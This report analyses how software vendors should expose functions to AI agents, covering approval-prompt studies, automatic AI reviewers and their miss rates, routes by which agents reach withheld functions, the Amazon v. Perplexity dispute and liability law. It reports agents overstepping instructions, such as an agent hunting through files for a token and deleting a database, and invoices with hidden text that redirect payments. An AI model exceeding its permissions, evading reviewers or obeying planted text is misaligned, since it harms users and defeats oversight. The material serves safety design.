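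Figures from real use are less dramatic but support the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are harmless and someone who read every one might approve nearly as many. It is more revealing that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command whose effect wasn't apparent.

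Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agent wrote, so developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check approval prompts carefully. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The heaviest users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

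Users pay more attention to plans. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Many of these rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another approach. But someone who rejects a plan has usually read it, and could therefore object if a plan for a small repair included deleting a database.

### From coding commands to a vendor's functions

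A developer approving a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) has a harder task than most users of business software. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in the file, and the confirmation prompt doesn't show the file's contents. "Delete customer Acme Ltd and its 214 invoices" is easier to judge, especially for someone who knows Acme. Coding sessions also produce far more prompts than an afternoon of invoicing.

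The best evidence on everyday actions comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 served the user's stated goals and seven went beyond them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount.

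The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, a far larger share than Anthropic's testers blocked, and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They most often blocked a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which seven people approved. But 12 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

These results are probably better than a vendor should expect. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. In real use, a user might approve hundreds of correct actions before seeing a wrong one. However, participants had no money or data at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users.

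Letting users set their own rules didn't solve the problem. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked to confirm each action. Yan can't explain the difference, and the comparison covers only the actions that triggered a prompt under participants' own rules. Still, a vendor that offers "always ask" as the cautious setting may be giving customers less protection than they think. Participants felt equally in control under every design, whatever they had allowed.

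### What a prompt is worth beside an undo period

The formula for the value of a call shows when a confirmation prompt is worthwhile. In the earlier example of deleting customer records, where one call in a thousand is a $50,000 mistake, a call without one loses $48 on average.

| Protection | Average value per call |
|---|---|
| Prompt that catches 13.6% of mistakes | −$41.20 |
| Prompt that catches 59.6% | −$18.20 |
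| 48-hour undo period that catches 90% | −$3.00 |
| The 59.6% prompt and the 48-hour undo period | −$0.02 |
| 30-day undo period that catches 99% | +$1.50 |
| The 59.6% prompt and the 30-day undo period | +$1.80 |

The combined rows assume that a user who wrongly approves a deletion is as likely as anyone else to notice the mistake later. On these numbers, a prompt alone never makes the deletion worthwhile. Adding a prompt to a short undo period brings the function close to breaking even. With a 30-day undo period, a prompt adds only 30 cents a call, the cost of 30 seconds of a user's time at $36 an hour. Each unnecessary prompt also makes the user a little less likely to read the next one.

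Vendors should therefore focus on undo wherever it is possible, and reserve confirmation prompts for actions such as sending, paying and exporting, where a correction may come too late.

### Automatic review in place of the user

Some hosts now use an AI model to answer most of these questions. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The apps allow actions that the reviewer considers safe and block risky ones, in which case Claude looks for another route. The published test results cover only Claude Code, so there is less evidence on how well the reviewer judges an email or a refund.

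Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps most planted text away from the reviewer. A fast check clears most actions, and a slower check examines any that the first one flags. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

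In Anthropic's own early tests, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since improved the reviewer but still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

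*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of Claude Code's automatic review, had less favourable results. It used 682 coding tasks that could lead to harm, with models from other companies as both the agent and the reviewer. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% for the same agent model without approval. Anthropic's own models might do better, and the comparison is rough because the run without approval used different software around the agent.

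The researchers think the main problem is missing information. The command `make clean` may remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file defines what "clean" means. They built a reviewer that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reads a short report of what changed. They tested it on pairs of tasks with identical commands, one dangerous and one safe. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous ones. With the report, those figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%.

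Suppose an invoicing service lets an agent run a saved rule called "remove inactive customers". The call looks the same whether the rule matches three customers or 3,000, so neither the user nor an automatic reviewer can tell how many it would remove. The vendor's server can count the matches before it changes anything.

However, an automatic reviewer may not see the preview. In Anthropic's original design, the reviewer didn't read tool results, so it wouldn't have seen a server's warning that a deletion would affect 3,000 customers. To get around this, the vendor can require the agent to include important facts, such as the customer's name and the number of records, in the call itself along with the rule's identifier. The server should reject the call if those facts don't match its own data.

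### Fewer questions, at the right moment

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the March invoices to 300 customers. Asking the user to confirm each one would train them to click without reading. Asking once at the start wouldn't help much either, because the agent hasn't written the invoices yet. The vendor should let the agent draft all 300 and then ask the user to confirm once, before it sends any.

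The confirmation page should state exactly what the action will do, using figures from the vendor's own database rather than the agent's summary. It might show that the batch contains 300 draft invoices worth $84,200, that two go to addresses the business has never used, and that one is ten times the customer's usual amount. The user can open those three and remove any that look wrong. As with payments, the approval should cover only the drafts on the page, so any later change to a draft requires a new approval.

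The server should block the action if it can't get confirmation, but refusing outright would make the product useless in most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues studied. The server can instead save the request and return a link to an approval page in the vendor's own product, which works whether or not the host supports elicitation. The page should require a fresh login, because an agent that controls the user's browser could otherwise approve its own request. The server should also report to the agent that the invoices are waiting for a person's approval and that repeating the call won't send them.

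Asking the user to confirm delays work that agents do when nobody is around. An agent that prepares invoices at 2 a.m. must hold them until someone arrives in the morning, which is usually acceptable for invoices but not for an urgent security fix. For urgent work, the customer can approve a narrow set of actions beforehand, with a limit and an expiry date, as with payment mandates.

The page also needs more than one way to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends separating the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. A user who removes one invoice from the batch may still want the other 299 sent, but a user who didn't want any sent needs a button that blocks sending for the rest of the task. Otherwise, the agent may prepare another batch. The paper also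 warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A vendor shouldn't remove the confirmation step automatically after 20 approvals in a row.

Vendors can check whether users read an approval page by measuring how long they take to approve. If most users approve a batch of 300 invoices within two seconds, the page isn't protecting them. The vendor could then show fewer details, highlight unusual invoices more clearly, or hold each batch for ten minutes after approval so the user can still cancel it.

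## Does withholding a function keep agents from using it?

When a vendor withholds a function from one connection, agents can often still reach it through another. A vendor that leaves "delete customer" off its MCP server, for example, usually still offers it through its API and user interface. These routes may have fewer safeguards than a tool built for agents would have had, so withholding the function can increase the risk to customers whose agents take them.

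### Four ways around a missing tool

The PocketOS agent used Railway's older API with a token it found in a file. Abdelwahab explains that this API had so few safeguards because customers' automated scripts depend on it to immediately run a command sent with a valid token. The API handled the agent's call the same way.

Agents can also reach a withheld function through an unofficial MCP server. Anyone can write a server that turns a vendor's API commands into tools, and users grant it permission as they would any other app. The vendor doesn't control which tools the server lists, how it describes them, or whether it prompts for confirmation.

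Many vendors also publish command-line tools, which let people control a service by typing commands. Coding agents routinely run typed commands, and Abdelwahab notes that most of them can use such a tool without a full description of it. Railway is making its command-line tool easier for agents to use, so a vendor may itself give agents another way to reach a function it has withheld.

An agent can also use a browser to click the same buttons as the user. This can be safer than using the API, because any protection the vendor built into the page applies to the agent too. On Railway's dashboard, that would have included the 48-hour undo. But a browser login has no scopes, so an agent that logs in to read one invoice can also open the settings page and change the business's bank details.

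| Route | What the agent needs | What may be missing | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older API | A stored token | Undo, confirmation, narrow scopes | Add the same undo and limits to the API |
| Unofficial server | The user's permission | The vendor's choice of tools and labels | Offer narrower permissions |
| Command-line tool | A login on the user's computer | The host's prompts for MCP tools | Enforce limits in the service itself |
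| Ordinary screen | A browser login | Scopes | Require a fresh login for risky pages |

### Sending email from Gmail

Google's Gmail server had no tool for sending email until November 2026, and it now lets only partners' agents send it. Users can still have an agent send email through other servers. PyPI's *Google Workspace MCP Server* describes an unofficial open-source server that sorts its tools into three tiers and includes sending in the smallest, so even a user who picks that tier to be cautious gets the function that Google withheld.

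The unofficial server also has some settings that restrict agents. One lets an agent write drafts but not send them, and another requests only read permission. But users have to choose these settings, because the server loads every tool by default.

Workato's Gmail server requests broad permissions by default, including one that covers reading, composing and sending email, unless the customer selects narrower ones. Bundling these actions weakens any restriction that exists only in the tool list. An agent with no send tool can still send email by calling Gmail's API directly if it can get a token with that permission.

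Google also announced its own Workspace MCP server alongside a command-line tool, according to Google Workspace's *New* (2026), a post from 1 May. The tool was presumably gws, which Google released in early March, according to heise online's *Control Gmail, Docs and Calendar via Terminal*.

According to Google's documentation for gws, copied in GitHub's *gws*, the tool builds its commands from Google's catalogue of API methods when it runs, rather than using a fixed list. Gmail's API has a method for sending messages, so gws can send email. Terminal Trove, a directory of command-line tools, also lists this use.

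Google intended agents to use gws. InfoQ (2026) reports that Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, introduced it as "built for humans and agents", and that it comes with instructions for agents covering every supported API. It can also run as an MCP server. Google was therefore promoting one tool that let agents send email while withholding that function from another tool.

A reasonable explanation for the difference is that the two tools have different users. Users of gws have to install it, set up access through Google Cloud and log in, so most are probably developers who know what they are enabling. Connecting Google's hosted server to a chatbot takes much less effort, and the person doing it may never have heard of prompt injection.

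Without a send tool, those users have a safe default. If planted text misleads their agent, the agent can't send an email through that connection, however the attacker words the instruction. Users who want an agent to send email have to deliberately choose another way to do it.

Withholding a function doesn't protect a user who has already set up another way to use it. If a developer has logged in to gws, a coding agent on the same computer may be able to send email through it, even if the developer set up gws for something else. The effort of finding another way also deters people more than agents, as the PocketOS agent's search for a token suggests.

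Google will require AI agents to use its MCP servers from February 2027, which should move most commercial developers off the older interface. But the requirement may do little to stop people from running unofficial servers with their own Google credentials, because Google may not be able to distinguish those servers' calls from an ordinary script's.

### When an official tool is safer than none

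A vendor can make agents less likely to use riskier routes by offering a safer one that does what users need. Abdelwahab describes Railway's MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. The access token expires quickly, and the user doesn't have to keep one on disk. An agent with a working connection has less reason to search the user's files for a token.

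An agent that can run commands on the user's computer can ignore the server's fixed set of tools and call the API directly, so Abdelwahab exaggerates in writing that those tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The server already existed when PocketOS lost its data, so adding undo to the API did more to protect customers in that position.

The earlier deletion example shows how much the old route matters. A deletion there loses $48 on average without an undo period and gains $1.50 with a 30-day one. Suppose customers want agents to make 1,000 deletions a month. Agents make 50 of those through the API whether or not the vendor offers an official tool, and the other 950 only if it does. The table gives the average net value of a month's deletions.

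| | API deletes immediately | API has the same 30-day undo |
|---|---|---|
| No official tool | −$2,400 | +$75 |
| Official tool with 30-day undo | −$975 | +$1,500 |

As long as the API deletes immediately, customers lose money on average, whether or not they have the official tool. The tool would help more if agents used it instead of the API. If only 10 deletions a month still went through the API, the total would rise to +$1,005. But the vendor can't count on agents switching, and adding undo to the API protects customers whose agents keep using it.

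Withholding makes more sense for email than for deletion, because an undo period can't retrieve a message that has arrived. If an official send tool with a confirmation step would stop 60% of unintended messages and other ways of sending would stop none, withholding the tool lets fewer unintended messages through only if less than 40% of the sending moves to those other ways. For deletion with a 30-day undo that catches 99% of mistakes, the threshold is only 1%. These thresholds leave out the value of the messages and deletions that users wanted.

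Adding safeguards to an old API can disrupt customers' scripts. An undo period rarely causes trouble, but a confirmation step would stop a script that runs overnight. The vendor could instead limit each script's token to the operations it needs and make old, broad tokens expire. Usage limits are easier to apply to both agent tools and older APIs. In May, Google announced usage tiers that cover both, partly to prevent large accidental data leaks.

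### Amazon v. Perplexity

Vendors may also withhold functions to protect their own business, as the AI search company Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent that can shop on Amazon's ordinary website.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyers, traces Amazon's dispute with Perplexity to November 2024, when Perplexity was buying goods for customers through its own Amazon accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop, but in August 2025 Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping from customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon says it blocked the agent and that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block. Amazon sued on 4 November 2025.

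Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and to respect a shop's decision not to take part. In its public statement, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect the choices of the restaurants they take orders for. Amazon also gives safety reasons in its letter. It cites reports that attackers could use planted instructions to make Comet steal data, and it objects that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details.

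Amazon also argues in the letter that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way. These are real drawbacks, but a customer could reasonably accept them to save time.

Perplexity replied that Amazon cares more about showing people ads and steering their purchases (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). In its appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and promote its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that shopping agents could cost Amazon tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue, because targeted ads don't work if no person sees them.

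On 9 March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet's agent from customers' Amazon accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeals court put that order on hold eight days later. The appeals court threw the order out on 4 August.

The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains:

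1. The user asks the agent to find or buy something.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. It called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents.

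Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. But the court was deciding whether to keep a temporary order, so its view of the evidence isn't a final finding that Comet is safe.

The decision is also narrow. Cooley, a law firm, warns that an AI company may still be liable under these laws if its own servers communicate directly with the website's. This could matter for agents that use a remote browser, such as ChatGPT's agent mode. The court left Amazon free to pursue other claims and to regulate access through its terms of service.

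Enforcing those terms could mean acting against customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, asks what legal risk users face if Perplexity isn't the one accessing the site. He worries that people could unknowingly break a website's rules, but he also sees a case for the law to support a shop that has clearly refused agents.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. No court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity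 may continue.

None of these rulings requires Amazon to let agents in. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

### Duties to give access

The EU's Data Act limits a vendor's ability to withhold data from a customer who wants to leave. It has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud services, including business software that customers use online. Providers must let customers switch to a competitor and take their data with them in a common machine-readable format. The notice period can be at most two months, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days after that.

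An invoicing vendor could therefore withhold "export all customers" from agents, as long as the business has another way to get its data. The delayed export described earlier would easily meet the deadlines. But a vendor that refused every export for safety reasons would probably break the law.

The Data Act also gives users of connected products, such as cars and factory machines, a right to the data those products generate. Users can have the data sent to a company they choose, such as the maker of an AI agent, but not to the large platforms that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", such as Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

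The Digital Markets Act requires Amazon, as a gatekeeper, to give EU shoppers, and companies they authorise, continuous access to the data from their use of its marketplace. A shopper's agent could use this right to read past orders, but not to place new ones.

EU payment law gives licensed outside companies the right to start a payment from a customer's bank account if the customer consents. The company must identify itself to the bank, and the bank can't refuse it just because it is a competitor. Similar rules for shopping agents would require them to identify themselves, as Amazon demands, but would stop Amazon from refusing them all.

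### Safety reason or commercial reason?

A simple test is whether the vendor gives the withheld function to its own agent. If a function is too dangerous for any agent, the vendor's agent shouldn't have it either. Railway does well on this test. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them, and outside agents get a similar review step through Railway's MCP server.

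Amazon's result is less clear. In May 2026, Amazon added its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to its search bar to compare and suggest products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). So Amazon accepts AI help with choosing products when the AI is its own and the shopper stays on its site. This doesn't show that Amazon would let its own agent place orders as freely as Comet does.

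The test can also be unfair to a vendor, whose own agent may be safer because the vendor can see the user's request, control the confirmation step and fix faults quickly. So it also matters whether an outside agent with the same protections could get the function. Outsiders can't tell whether one could get Gmail's send tool, because Google hasn't published its conditions for partners.

A restriction based on safety should also depend on how dangerous each function is. Amazon asked Perplexity and Meta to remove Amazon from their agents, which rules out even searching for products. If mistaken orders were the main worry, Amazon could let agents search and fill a basket, then have the customer pay on Amazon's own page. Slack's limits on reading messages also may not be based on safety, because they depend mainly on who made the app.

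A vendor's safety reason can be valid even when the vendor also has a commercial motive. Amazon has a good case for requiring agents to identify themselves, since it can't apply stricter checks to an agent that looks like Chrome. But Perplexity has reason to fear that Amazon would use the identification to block it. A shop could resolve this by committing to admit identified agents that meet its published security rules, and by applying the same rules to its own agents.

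## Who should answer for the damage when an exposed function is misused?

The party that could have prevented the damage at the lowest cost should usually pay for it. When an agent does something irreversible, that party is often the vendor, because it could have added an undo period for all its customers at once. But contracts and older laws now mostly treat an agent's call as the customer's own act, so the customer bears the loss.

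### Claude's directory terms

A vendor that lists its server in Claude's directory must indemnify Anthropic, meaning it covers the cost if someone makes a claim against Anthropic. The current terms apply this to any claim "arising from or related to" the vendor's software or users' interactions with it. An earlier version had almost the same clause, but it applied only to MCP servers and lacked the words "or related to".

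The clause makes no exception for mistakes by Claude. In the tests described earlier, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had set that action to require approval. Suppose the same fault let Claude delete a business's customer records through a vendor's tool, and the business sued Anthropic. The vendor might have to pay even though its software had worked correctly. Courts often look for explicit wording before they make one company pay for another's carelessness, so Anthropic's claim might fail, but a small vendor would need a lawyer to find out.

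Vendors also guarantee that their software and its ordinary use comply with the law and with Anthropic's directory policy, and that the information they give Anthropic is accurate and up to date. A vendor that submits a deletion tool labelled read-only has probably broken the guarantee of accuracy. Vendors must investigate reports of security flaws with reasonable care. Anthropic may test or remove a listing at any time but has no duty to monitor it.

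These terms bind only the vendor and Anthropic. A user who loses data can still make a claim against either company, subject to the user's agreement with each.

### Banks' terms for outside agents

Large US banks have recently written terms that make customers responsible for what agents do. In October 2026, Citi didn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Customers could still give some providers read-only access. A month later, Citi updated its online agreement to caution customers against using such agents at all, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026).

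Under Citibank's new agreement, a customer who gives an outside agent access to an account is responsible for everything the agent does there, even if someone hacks the agent. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report, adds that JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had already tightened their rules, and that Wells Fargo's changes would take effect on 24 November.

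Banks are reasonably concerned that they may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Similarly, a vendor may see an agent's tool call without seeing what the user authorised. But Citi's terms put the loss on the customer even where the bank could easily have stopped it, for example by holding the first large payment to a new account for a day. In December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks were unfairly making customers liable, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

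### The agent as its user's tool

US law on electronic contracts starts from a similar position. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that nearly every state has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can act without a person reviewing each action, and its official comments describe these programs as tools of the people who use them. So if a company's program orders goods, the company has ordered them, even if no one reviewed the order.

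According to the comments, this is because a tool has no will of its own. The comments also say that AI might one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

The act protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, and the site takes the order without giving the shopper a chance to correct it. The shopper can cancel if they promptly report the mistake, return the goods and haven't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* enacts the rule in nearly identical words.

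But if the shopper's own AI agent orders 1,000 by mistake, this rule doesn't apply, because it covers only errors that a person makes. The shopper would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually less generous. The act therefore gives shops much more reason to show people a confirmation screen than to build an equivalent for agents.

Another rule in the act covers errors by people or machines when a buyer and a seller have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them follows it. Suppose they agree that the seller will email a summary of every large order and wait for a reply. If the seller ships an agent's mistaken order without sending the summary, the buyer can probably cancel. According to the act's comments, the party that skipped the procedure was in the best position to avoid the problem. A vendor and a business customer could agree on a similar procedure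 for agents' orders today. But the act mainly concerns whether a transaction is binding, so it wouldn't settle who pays for a deleted database.

Courts have decided very little about AI agents directly. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the appeals court treated Perplexity's agent as its user's tool, but only for the purposes of anti-hacking laws. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court refused to set general rules for agents and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law on compensation for harm outside a contract. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents.

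The lawyer Zefang Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. When it shops for its user, it is acting for the user, but if the company behind it also uses the login to collect data for its own project, the company is acting for itself. Wu developed the test for access to websites, but argues that the law of agency allocates responsibility for an agent's conduct in the same way. The test doesn't settle cases of prompt injection, where the agent is acting for an attacker whom nobody can find.

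### Europe's rules for unsafe software

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December).

The directive wouldn't cover most of the losses described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. A family could claim if an agent erased their photos because of a defect in the photo service, but a business that lost its customer database couldn't. The directive also doesn't cover data that an agent leaks without destroying it, or money that it sends to a fraudster.

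Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider foreseeable uses of the product and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A photo service that publishes an MCP server would therefore struggle to argue that it never expected an agent to delete photos. Adding an undo period later doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. But a vendor that still controls its software can be liable for failing to provide an update necessary for safety.

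Several of the rules favour the person who lost the photos:

- If the claim is plausible, the vendor has to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its logs of the agent's calls.
- A court must presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.
- An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the vendor's liability, although carelessness by the person claiming can.
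- If the vendor and the company behind the agent are both liable, the person can claim the full amount from either.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a vendor can't use its terms to escape liability to the injured person. Anthropic's indemnity could still affect which company ultimately pays, because the directive lets companies settle that between themselves. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, which probably covers many of the servers in the MCP registry.

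Another EU law, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), sets security requirements for software and connected devices. It took effect on 10 December 2024, and manufacturers must meet its main requirements by 11 December 2027, according to the online guide *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. One of these is to sell products with a secure default configuration unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product, according to the wording reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*.

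This requirement applies most clearly to software that customers install, such as a command-line tool or an MCP server on their own computer. A regulator could reasonably find that a server that can write to live data by default isn't secure, but the requirement hasn't taken effect yet, so no regulator has had to decide.

The two laws also interact. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, an insecure default could therefore make it much easier to win compensation for lost personal data.

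### Payments by a deceived agent

Payment rules usually protect customers from payments they didn't authorise, so a customer's protection depends largely on what they authorise by setting up an agent. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, the London security institute, works through an example under UK law. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

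The business has two possible ways to get its money back, and neither clearly works. One is a refund from its bank, because banks must refund payments that the customer didn't consent to. But customers can consent in advance, and this business had told the agent to pay invoices, so the bank could argue that the business authorised the payment. The business could reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers at their known accounts, not whatever account an invoice named. The UK rules come from the EU's payment directive, which also makes consent the test.

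Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a payment themselves. The business is small enough to qualify, but the rules describe a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software. A bank could argue under the first set of rules that the business made the payment, and under the second that nobody deceived the business.

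The US has a similar gap. *AI Agents Can Move Money*, an article from August 2026, explains that the federal rule on electronic payments, Regulation E, protects consumers from unauthorised transfers but usually not from payments they approved after a scammer deceived them. It is unclear how this applies to an agent. The protection also excludes transfers by a person the consumer has given the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop them. A bank could argue that this exclusion covers an agent with the customer's login, and the customer could answer that software isn't a person. Citi's new terms don't settle this, because US law doesn't let banks take away consumers' rights under the rule by agreement.

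The UK's Financial Conduct Authority issued guidance on agents in November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that financial firms remain responsible for complying with the regulator's rules even when another company supplies their AI. The regulator also asks firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. It asks them to consider the liabilities they might take on by accepting an agent's payments, but it doesn't decide who pays when an agent is deceived.

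### The cheapest way to prevent the loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss from an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. This gives that party a reason to prevent the next accident and minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

The case for holding the vendor responsible is strong when deletion is permanent, because the vendor can protect against mistakes for less money than its customers can. Suppose the invoicing service has 20,000 customers, and an undo period costs $60,000 to build and $10,000 a year in storage, or $3.50 per customer in the first year. If each customer instead spent two hours checking its agents' permissions and setting up backups, at $40 an hour, the cost would be $80 per customer, or $1.6 million in total. The vendor also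 knows which of its functions are irreversible, while many customers don't.

The vendor's best defence is that it sees only a valid token and a single call. This defence is fairly weak for deletion, because the vendor can provide an undo period without knowing what the user asked for. It is much stronger for an email to a new address, because the vendor can't recall the email or compare it with the user's request.

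The host has the conversation, so it can compare a call with what the user asked for. Yao and colleagues also found that the host's default settings largely determine whether anyone approves a call. But vendors often leave out warning labels, so many hosts have poor information about the tools. A reasonable division would make the host answer for ignoring a correct label, and the vendor for a missing or false one.

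A customer that builds its own agent with a software development kit is also the host, and it decides whether the agent asks for approval. Most of the kits that Yao and colleagues examined offer a way to add an approval step, but none requires one by default. A customer that doesn't add one has little reason to blame the vendor for its absence, though the kit's developer could have chosen a safer default.

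The case for holding the model's developer liable is that one improvement to the model reaches every agent built on it. Models differ widely in how well they resist planted text, so better training helps. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that assigning liability properly would push companies to make such improvements. It gives the example of Google's AI search summaries, which tests found to be wrong about 10% of the time. The post argues that it would be good if the law forced Google to invest until harmful errors became very rare.

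However, a search summary is entirely Google's own product. The developer of a model that runs inside another company's agent doesn't know what a token permits or whether a deletion is reversible, and it can't guarantee that the model will never misread a task. If it had to pay for every mistake, it would be insuring databases whose value it doesn't know against losses that a vendor could prevent with an undo period.

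The customer knows which data is critical to the business, chooses which token to give the agent, and can keep a separate backup. These precautions often take little effort, but only if the customer understands the choice. A customer who picks a full-access token over a clearly labelled read-only one should bear more of the loss than a customer who was never offered a narrower token.

| What went wrong | Who could usually prevent it most cheaply | How |
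|---|---|---|
| An agent permanently deleted data | Vendor | Add an undo period |
| An agent did something outside the user's request | Host | Check the call against the request, or ask the user |
| An agent obeyed planted text | Host and model developer | Keep untrusted text away from risky tools; train the model to resist it |
| A token allowed far more than the task needed | Vendor if it offered nothing narrower, otherwise the customer | Offer or choose a narrower token |
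| A person approved a fake invoice | Customer | Check the bank details |

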